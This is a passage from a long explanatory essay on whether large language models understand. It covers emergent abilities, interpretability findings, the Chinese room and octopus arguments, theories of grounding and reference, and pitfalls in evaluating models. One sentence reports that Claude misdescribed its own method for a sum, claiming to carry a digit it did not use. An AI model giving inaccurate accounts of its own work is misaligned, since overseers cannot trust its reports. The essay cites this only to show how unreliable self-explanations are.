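The most technical version of the magic claim concerns scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. (Others use "emergent" for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out. In that sense an emergent ability needn't be sudden.)

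"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives dozens of examples of abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

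Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often produces the jump. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{whole answer right})\approx p^{\,n},\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens}\approx n(1-p)$$

For an answer of ten tokens, steady progress on each token looks like this:

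| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The last column falls in equal steps, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model would probably score zero on a 100-question test, and the second might too.

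Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that prediction error on six of their tasks fell even among small models that scored no better than chance. But they objected that abilities also jump on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to produce a long string without a mistake.

Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 20% to 49% gains nothing, and at 51% it gets full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which in such cases is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, and the jumps disappeared. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, it improved smoothly, and a larger test showed that even the small models beat chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed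 on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice.

The reply shows that some claimed jumps are artefacts, not that all are, as its authors acknowledge. The choice of score also isn't arbitrary. Someone who needs the answer to a sum can't use one with a wrong digit, so for that person the jump is real, even if a finer measure would have shown earlier signs of it.

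### What remains of the jumps

Later research has found that some sudden jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining error falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains with smoother scores. Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by a model's error rather than its size. The paper also reports a different explanation from Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

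Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that both sides have overlooked chance. Researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small ones, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with some hints about the positions of digits, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of models that succeeded grew gradually with size. Someone who trained a single model of each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

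The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. The researchers also found two groups when they took a model with 0.5 billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and output weights 80 times, and retrained each version on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. But one group had failed to learn even the multiple-choice format, so this jump partly reflects learning how to answer the test and is weaker evidence of knowledge of the subjects.

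In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models when an ability appeared. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, ten of each size with different random starts. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned it, though at different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. The probability of the right number typically rose sharply between two saved snapshots of training.

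Over the same interval, some attention heads began to attend to the previous token and others to the place to copy from. Before that, they had spread their attention almost evenly. The researchers ran the earlier snapshot but forced 16 of its heads to use the later attention patterns. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier snapshot had done worse mainly because it lacked those patterns.

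So far, scoring explains many of the published jumps, but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that pretraining error is a good guide to ability as long as the training data stay the same. Model size is a much less reliable guide. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of large models to see how much they vary.

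None of this is evidence of magic, meaning an ability without a cause. Nanda's network improved suddenly at modular addition, but the circuit had been forming over thousands of training passes. A jump in scores can be surprising and still have an ordinary explanation in the weights.

### What "nobody knows how they work" gets right

Developers design a model's architecture, write the program that trains it, and can read every weight. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly 400 billion multiplications and as many additions for each token, and anyone with the hardware could record every one of these operations as the model produces an answer.

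However, such a record would explain almost nothing, because it wouldn't show which steps mattered, what they represented, or how the model would have answered a slightly different question. To explain the computation, researchers need a much shorter description that still predicts its results. They have one for Nanda's network. For a large model, they have such descriptions only for fragments, such as the route from Dallas to Austin, and not for most of the computation behind a typical answer.

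Some critics doubt that this will improve much. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and notes that Google DeepMind gave lower priority to its main method in March 2025. This is too harsh as a general verdict, since researchers have predicted specific mistakes from mechanisms they found, but it is closer to the truth about whole answers from large models.

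So "nobody knows how they work" is true only in the sense that nobody can explain most of what a large model computes. People do know how the models are built, and explanation is possible, as each circuit that researchers work out helps to show. Being unable to explain what a model is computing is also no basis for claiming that it is computing nothing interesting.

### From the training objective to "nothing more"

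The opposite error starts from something people do know, which is how training works. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next word.
2. A system trained for a task does nothing beyond what the description of that task mentions.
3. Therefore a language model does nothing but predict the next word.

The middle premise, which people usually leave unstated, is false. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, and it has produced eyes, immune systems and the ability to navigate by the stars. Training rewarded Nanda's network only for right answers, and the network learned to compute sines and cosines.

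The conclusion is also ambiguous. It is true as a description of the output, because every run of a model ends in probabilities for the next token. But the format of an output places few limits on the computation that produces it. A pocket calculator, for example, only lights up segments on a display, but it still adds numbers.

A more careful critic could replace the middle premise with the weaker claim that training on prediction tends to produce shallow statistics, because these are often good enough. This hypothesis is reasonable and has some evidence behind it, such as the heuristics that models use for multiplication and the Manhattan network that couldn't handle a detour. But the critic then has to show, task by task, that the model relies on shallow statistics, because the training objective alone is no longer enough to prove it.

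Predictions based on the training objective alone have been wrong before. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or its training on next-word prediction might explain the failure, and they proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design as GPT-3 and the same kind of objective, once it had 540 billion weights. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who says "it just predicts the next word" what they expect the model to be unable to do.

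### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase for the deflationary view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Most of the paper is about problems with ever larger models, including energy use, biased and undocumented training data, and harm to people the data misrepresent. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the choice of words.

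This description makes one claim about mechanism and another about meaning. The first can be tested, and it is wrong as a general account. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas when researchers replaced one of its internal results with another, and Othello-GPT adjusted its moves to boards that no legal game could produce. Neither model was stitching together sequences it had seen. The description does fit some behaviour, such as reciting *Harry Potter*, and it was easier to defend in 2021, before any of these experiments.

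On meaning, Bender and colleagues argue separately that training on text alone gives a model access to the form of language but not to what people use it to communicate. This argument doesn't depend on the model being simple, so finding complex mechanisms inside the model wouldn't by itself refute it.

Their paper also warns against the magic error. People are so used to finding a mind behind fluent language that they supply the meaning themselves when they read a model's output. This is a good reason not to infer understanding from fluency, but it is a point about readers and doesn't settle what the model did to produce the text.

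### Planning a rhyme

"Only predicting the next word" can also suggest that a model looks just one word ahead. Lindsey and colleagues used rhyming couplets to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. If Claude had improvised until the end and only then looked for a rhyme, features for the rhyming word should have become active just before it was due. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce words leading up to the rhyme, including "like", which sets up the comparison.

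The researchers confirmed that Claude was using these features by changing them at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this broke the rhyme. They repeated the test on 25 poems, replacing the planned word with one from another poem, and in 70% of them Claude ended the line with the new word.

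The training objective helps explain why a model would learn to plan a rhyme in advance. Poets choose the middle of a line so that it leads to the rhyme, so a network with a good guess at the rhyme can predict each word in the middle more accurately. The word "only" in the slogan is wrong because planning of this kind is a way of predicting the next word.

"Planning" here means that Claude represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. It doesn't require intention or awareness of having a plan. The experiment looked at one model planning about one line ahead, so it provides little evidence about how far ahead models plan in an essay or a proof.

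## What "understanding" could mean

Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. This planning is evidence that it understood the poem in some senses of "understand", but not in others.

This vagueness affects even surveys of experts. A 2022 survey asked 480 researchers in language technology whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The researchers had to decide for themselves what counts as non-trivial, so two of them could have given opposite answers while expecting the same of such a model.

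### Four senses of the word

People who argue about whether models understand usually have one of these senses in mind:

- **Responding correctly.** To understand a subject is to answer questions about it well and to explain the answers. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) builds a general framework on this idea, which people can adapt by varying the questions, answers and explanations.
- **Grasping connections.** To understand a subject is to see how its parts depend on one another, and so to be able to work out what would change if one of them were different.
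- **Referring.** To understand a word is to use it about the thing it stands for, so that "Paris" is about the city and not just a sound that goes with other sounds.
- **Experiencing.** Understanding can also be something a person feels, as when a listener suddenly gets a joke.

Suppose a user asks a model why people can't tickle themselves, and it correctly answers that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and weakens them. The user then describes a machine that lets people stroke their own palms but delays each stroke by a fifth of a second. A model that has only stored the standard explanation might repeat it and answer that the machine won't tickle. A model that connects the missing tickle with the brain's prediction would answer that it might, because the stroke arrives later than the brain predicted. So a model can answer the first question correctly without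 grasping that connection.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a sceptical view on which neither model understands the word "tickle", because neither has ever felt one. On this view, understanding the word means linking it to a sensation rather than to other words. Other philosophers separate understanding from experience. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), for example, argues that understanding language doesn't require consciousness.

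### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which look to him like meaningless squiggles, and a set of rules in English for matching some squiggles with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are excellent answers. The argument is:

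1. A person can carry out a program by hand and give the same answers as a computer that runs it.
2. The person in the room does this without understanding any Chinese.
3. A computer has nothing, simply as a computer, that this person lacks.
4. Therefore no computer understands Chinese solely because it runs the right program.

"Solely" matters because Searle thinks brains understand through their causal powers, which an artificial system would have to duplicate. He argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He accepts that computers can usefully simulate thought, which he calls weak AI.

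The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists the best-known objection first and calls it the systems reply. On this view, the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

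In his answer, Searle assumes that if a system inside someone's head understood Chinese, the person would understand it too. This isn't at all obvious, because people have no access to most of what their brains compute. The person's ignorance of Chinese is therefore much weaker evidence about the system he is running than about himself.

The thought experiment is also more informative about some senses of "understand" than others. Searle stipulates that the room responds correctly. Whether it grasps connections depends on the rules, which he leaves open. It doesn't if they amount to a table of stored conversations, as in Block's imaginary machine, but it might if following them involves keeping track of who did what in a story and working out the consequences. The thought experiment is most persuasive about experience, since the only conscious being in the room has no sense of understanding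 the symbols, and about reference, since nothing in the room seems to connect the symbols to what they stand for.

A person with a rule book is also a misleading picture of a modern model. Llama 3.1 405B performs about 800 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a person who did one every second would need about 25,000 years to produce a single token. Searle's argument doesn't logically depend on speed, but it does rely on an intuition about what the room contains, and few people have reliable intuitions about a process of that size.

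### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar thought experiment to systems that learn from text. ("NLU" stands for natural-language understanding.) Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. The argument goes roughly as follows:

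1. A language model learns only from the form of language, meaning the words and their order.
2. Meaning is a relation between these forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
3. A learner can't work out this relation from the forms alone.
4. Therefore a model that learns only from form can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away if a castaway asked a question about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch.

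The argument is about meaning, not performance, so the failed prediction doesn't refute it, but the failure does remove its most direct evidence. The premise about form also doesn't describe most current chatbots, which take in images and are trained partly on people's judgements of their answers. So the argument now applies mainly to base models trained only on text.

For those models, there is still a test that the octopus would fail. If someone showed the octopus several objects and asked which was the coconut, its skill with the word wouldn't help. It might know that coconuts are brown and hairy without knowing what "brown" and "hairy" stand for.

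### Meaning from relations among words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. Some meaningful expressions refer to nothing. There are no aphid-sized accordions, and there can't be a perpetual motion machine, but both phrases make sense. Expressions can also differ in meaning but refer to the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, although people once thought they were different things.

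Their example of an ordinary object is a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use stamps made of scent. Nobody has considered every such case in advance, but people can still recognise these as stamps because they know what a stamp does. Someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

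A model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite evidence that models trained on text recover much of the geometry of colour, in which red is closer to orange than to green. When researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, it could produce codes for other colours.

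Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have exactly the concepts people have. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like. People likewise lacked part of the concept of water before they discovered that it was H₂O, but the word already had a meaning.

The main difficulty is that the same relations can fit more than one world. A model can learn from text that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand, and that east is to the right of someone facing north. Nearly all such statements would also fit a mirror image of our world, so they don't establish which side is left. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something other than coherence has to pick out those that fit the real world. They make an exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning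 consists in how they combine with other expressions.

### Meaning from a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires a link to the world but argue that text can provide one. In their example, ants moving through sand at a picnic happen to trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

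Suppose Luke got the sentence from a very short article, and it is all he has ever read about Peano. His only real belief about Peano is false, and he couldn't tell him from Gödel. So it can't be Luke's knowledge that makes his word refer to Peano. Drawing on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen argue:

1. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
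2. So a speaker can refer to something without any experience of it or any substantial true beliefs about it.
3. The text that a model learns from has the same kind of history.
4. If the model also belongs to the community, its words refer to things too.

Putnam's example of elms and beeches shows how common this is. Many people can't tell the two trees apart. If someone like this points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, not meaningless. Their word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because they rely on experts to identify the trees.

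Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, since it is an open question whether a model belongs to a linguistic community. One objection is that a speaker has to intend to refer to something. If this means intending to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke is a counterexample, because he refers to Peano even though Gödel fits his belief better. A weaker requirement is that the speaker intends to use the word as others do. This is harder to dismiss, and nobody has established what would count as such an intention in a model.

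Even if the argument succeeds, we learn little from it about understanding. A photocopy of Luke's message also contains a word that refers to Peano, and the photocopier understands nothing. (Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers, and they argue only about the words.) Luke himself is the reverse of the tickling example, because his word refers to Peano but he has almost no grasp of how Peano connects with anything else.

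### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models face the same problem, with vectors in place of symbols, but can solve it.

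"Grounding" itself has several meanings, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate using the concept of a dog:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements associated with dogs |
| Relational | Other concepts, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

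They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. Even an image of a dog needs something that makes it an image *of* a dog. To illustrate, they imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have much more information about the world than a language model, but it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world.

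The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the thing, through some chain of causes. The chain can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned of it from others.
- **Selection.** Evolution, learning or training has given the state the function of carrying that information.

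The selection condition explains how a representation can be wrong. A neuron that evolved to detect edges misrepresents what is there if it fires when there is no edge. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke wasn't selected to carry that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think models meet the information condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. For selection, they rely mainly on later training that rewards accurate answers. Rewarding a model for saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia favours internal states that match a fact about Australia. They argue more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough, as when a network learns to track the board in a game.

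Later training may not select for accuracy, though. People reward answers they believe or like, which is how the claim about ketchup and smoothies came to be preferred. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that models therefore get their connection to the world from the people who rate them. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, but a model's training depends on someone's opinion of its words. This objection is weaker when a program tests the model's answers, for example by running code the model wrote, because whether the code works isn't a matter of opinion. But such tests cover only a small part of what models talk about.

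Cojocariu also objects, more generally, that no test in words could distinguish real grounding from great skill with language. A child can recognise cats and care about them before learning the word "cat". He thinks grounding consists in such encounters, which text can't convey. Since he defines grounding as something organisms achieve through experience, no discovery about a text-trained model's answers or internal activity could show that he is wrong.

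*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) combines the appeal to history with the appeal to relations. It argues that if models refer to things at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in the relations among words, and that training can turn these relations into stable numerical ones.

Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their case on The Brains Blog in 2026. They say explicitly that a system can have internal states with content without understanding language, having a mind or being conscious. On their account, even a system far simpler than anything we would say understands can have internal states that refer to something. One commenter objected that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature although the thermometer understands nothing. Another pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of industrial controllers to guide successful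 behaviour. These objections would be serious if the account were a theory of understanding.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz begin with connections instead of reference. They follow a long tradition in philosophy on which understanding something means grasping how its parts hang together. Ludwig Wittgenstein, for example, described it as "seeing connections". They distinguish three tiers, and each requires something different inside the model:

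| Tier | What the model connects | What this requires inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or appearances of the same thing | A feature that responds to all of them, responds most strongly to that thing, and affects the output |
| State-of-the-world | Things and properties that go together in the world | Links between features that match the facts, with updates during a run if the facts change |
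| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that works out the answers, so that the model no longer depends on memorised cases |

A feature for transport infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates conceptual understanding. It responded to descriptions or pictures of trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and even to wormholes. Researchers have to change a feature to show that it also affects the output. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model generated claims that it was the bridge.

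Linking "cat" to "mammal" is still part of conceptual understanding, because being a mammal is part of being a cat. "Marie Curie was a physicist" belongs to the state-of-the-world tier because it could have been false. A model can store this fact permanently in its weights, but an Othello board changes with every move, so Othello-GPT has to update its representation as it reads the game.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is Nanda's network for modular addition, which replaced memorised sums with a rule. Many models also have an induction head, an attention head that works with an earlier one to find the last place where the current token occurred and copy what came next. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, this mechanism helps the model complete a later "Michael" with "Jordan". The mechanism is general enough to work equally well on random tokens, but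 Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't bring any facts together under a principle.

Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish between crystallised understanding, which is fixed during training, and fluid understanding, which means finding a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem. Nanda's circuit is an example of crystallised understanding. Chollet's puzzles with coloured grids test for the fluid kind, which Beckmann and Queloz think models typically find harder. They argue that a model can do badly at such puzzles and still have a crystallised understanding of a rule it has already learned.

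### Good mechanisms next to crude ones

The tiers classify mechanisms, and a single model contains many of them. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix", in which recitation and shallow rules of thumb run in parallel with the mechanisms in their three tiers. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, including football. The name makes "basketball" more likely and the alternatives less likely, and the two effects add up to produce the answer.

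A study by Jack Merullo and colleagues separated the two kinds of mechanism more systematically. Some weights matter for many inputs, while others matter only for a few. When the researchers removed specialised weights, the model became worse at reciting texts and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

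A crude mechanism can also override a good one. In studies of how language models handle logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that processes an argument's form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override this circuit. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that begins "All apples are vegetations" than one that begins "All apples are edible fruits".

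Beckmann and Queloz compare the mixture of mechanisms inside a model to a very large committee whose members vary in expertise and mostly work alone. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. They think the mixture doesn't rule out understanding but makes the model's answers less trustworthy. Even a long run of correct answers may not show which mechanisms produced them.

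### Is making connections enough?

One objection is that this standard is too easy to meet. A pocket calculator also has a compact circuit that works out the answer to any sum in its range, but few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that Nanda's network learned its rule from examples, while an engineer designed the calculator's. But if someone copied the trained weights into a new network, the copy would compute the same thing without having learned anything. If the original understands and the copy doesn't, understanding depends on a system's history as well as its mechanisms.

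Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, since it unifies many facts, relies on true statements about angles and generalises to new cases. But the network can apply its rule only to its own 113 numbers. A stricter standard would require a system to use a principle in different settings. Llama 3.1 8B does better here, because it uses the same neurons to add numbers and to work out dates. The stricter standard seems closer to what people mean when they say a student understands addition, though it makes understanding a matter of degree.

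Another objection is that a useful variable inside a system needn't be about anything. An anonymous reviewer raised this with Beckmann and Queloz, using a climate model as an example. The model might have no explicit variable for jet streams, the fast winds high in the atmosphere, but someone with the right background knowledge could detect them in its calculations. Nobody would conclude that the climate model understands jet streams, so why should we say that Othello-GPT understands the state of the board?

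Beckmann and Queloz give three answers:

- **Format.** Linear probes can find the board, so the network represents it in a simple way and not as a tangle that only a complicated decoder could read.
- **Layout.** The directions that represent neighbouring squares tend to be close together. (This is the weakest evidence. Li and colleagues found a fainter version of the same pattern when they trained probes on random mixtures of the numbers that encode the moves, so the method may produce some of it, and nobody has shown that the network uses it.)
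- **Effect.** Changing the represented board changes the moves that the network predicts.

The point about effects separates the two cases less well than it seems to, because changing the winds that make up a jet stream in a climate model would also change its forecast. It may be better to accept that both systems represent something but deny that this is enough for understanding. The objection would then be another argument for a stricter standard.

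Other critics think understanding requires norms, goals or a body. The argument from norms is that having a concept means being able to misapply it, so something has to determine which uses are correct. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people judge models' answers as right or wrong, and that training gives models' features a function they can fail to perform. A critic could respond that these norms belong to the people who build and use the model, and that the model has nothing at stake, whereas a frog does. It is hard to settle whether understanding requires a personal stake, because people are the clearest example of beings that understand, and they always have one.

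The argument from goals is that speakers use words to achieve something. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish between intending a meaning, which on their view requires only that the words come from an internal state with that meaning, and intending to have an effect, which requires some planning. In 2022 they thought models probably plan in a limited way, and Claude's rhymes now provide direct evidence of this. But choosing words to reach a rhyme is much simpler than choosing them to change someone's mind.

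Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Connecting a language model to a robot adds nothing if the model just passes commands to a separate controller. They find newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics more interesting, because training links what the system perceives and does to whether it succeeds. If understanding does require a body, that counts against models trained only on text, but not against every possible machine.

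### More than one kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that humans and machines may have different kinds of understanding. On their account, people understand through concepts, compact models of how things work and what causes what. People can build these from little data and use them to explain events and imagine alternatives. Language models instead rely on more statistical relations than any person could take in. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it still makes sense to call such relations "shortcuts" if they give a system the same abilities as human understanding.

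One of their examples is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins with superhuman ability. Piantadosi and Hill mention that AlphaFold often places parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data included no zinc ions. Mitchell and Krakauer expect large statistical models to do best on problems that need a lot of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where data is scarce but the causes are clear.

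They were writing about models of GPT-3's generation, and the contrast now looks too sharp. Nanda's network replaced a table of answers with a compact rule, and Claude gets from Dallas to Austin by using an intermediate fact that researchers can swap for another. Beckmann and Queloz's account suggests that a model can contain both compact mechanisms and a lot of statistical detail.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their 2026 summary that if models do have internal states with content, these may not match human concepts, because the distinctions that help a model predict text or earn rewards may differ from those people make. A feature that researchers label "dog" could track something that usually coincides with dogs but has no name in any language.

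Recognising several kinds of understanding avoids treating the human kind as the only possible one. But it also makes it easy to explain any success by inventing a new kind. To be useful, each proposed kind needs a description of what a system with it can do and where it will fail.

### What evidence can settle

Once someone has specified the questions, tests can settle whether a model answers them correctly. The choice of questions depends on the purpose, so a hospital and a school might reasonably choose different ones for the same model.

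Researchers can also test whether a model uses a particular connection, for example by changing an intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes to match. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick similarly argues that researchers should examine models' representations for the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, and not rely on thought experiments alone. But no experiment can determine how many connections a model needs, or how free of crude shortcuts it has to be, before we say that it understands, because that depends on how we define "understand".

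Evidence can establish where a model's words came from, what information its internal states carry and what training rewarded, but not which of these facts matter to whether the words refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen look to the history of a word, Coelho Mollo and Millière to the selection of internal states, and Cojocariu to an organism's own encounters with things. They could agree on all this evidence about a model and still disagree about whether its words refer.

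We can also define "understanding" to include conscious experience, but the definition can't settle whether a model has such experience, and there is no agreed test. What a model says about its experience is poor evidence, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Anyone who argues that models don't understand because they aren't conscious therefore has to defend both the definition and the claim that models aren't conscious.

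## What a model's answers can show about understanding

Few students could memorise the answer to every question that might come up in an exam, so a student who does well has probably understood the subject. This inference is less safe for a language model, which can store far more than a student can and can fail for reasons that have little to do with the subject.

### Why one answer shows so little

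When a model answers a hard exam question correctly, it may have worked out the answer, or the question and its answer may have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Block's imaginary machine, with its stored conversations, is the extreme case. The model may also have used a shortcut, a clue that tends to accompany the right answer but isn't what makes it right.

The classic example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans stopped when the questioner's posture changed at the right number, and that he failed if the questioner didn't know the answer. A model could similarly do well on a multiple-choice test by picking the longest option, if the test's writers tended to make the right one the longest.

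An answer marked wrong is ambiguous too. The model may have given the right answer in a format that the marking program rejects, run out of space before finishing, or misread a picture.

Probability theory gives a way to express how much an answer shows. Let $U$ mean that the model has grasped a particular connection, $N$ that it hasn't, and $a$ that it gives a certain answer. Then

$$\frac{P(U\mid a)}{P(N\mid a)}=\frac{P(a\mid U)}{P(a\mid N)}\times\frac{P(U)}{P(N)}$$

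When asked why people can't tickle themselves, a model that has grasped the explanation might answer correctly 95% of the time, and one that has only stored it 90% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds of $U$ by only 1.06. For the follow-up question about a machine that delays each stroke, the figures might be 80% and 20%, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by 4. These invented numbers illustrate why a good test is one on which the competing explanations predict different answers.

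Asking a model how it got its answer is a poor substitute for testing it, because its explanation can be wrong. Claude, for example, said it had carried a digit in a sum that it had done in another way.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's underlying ability, from performance, what the person does with it on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students. One does well on a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, while the other knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. Psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities, but the paper points out that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for good performance without competence.

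Comparisons between models and people can also be uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the people in an experiment may get instructions, practice rounds and attention checks, while the model gets only the question.

Researchers can look at the probabilities behind a model's answer, which they can't do with the anxious student. In a false-belief test, for example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer, someone moves them to a bag while she is out, and the model has to say where she will look first. A base model might ramble instead of answering in the required format, yet give "drawer" a much higher probability than "bag" as the next word after "Anna looks in the".

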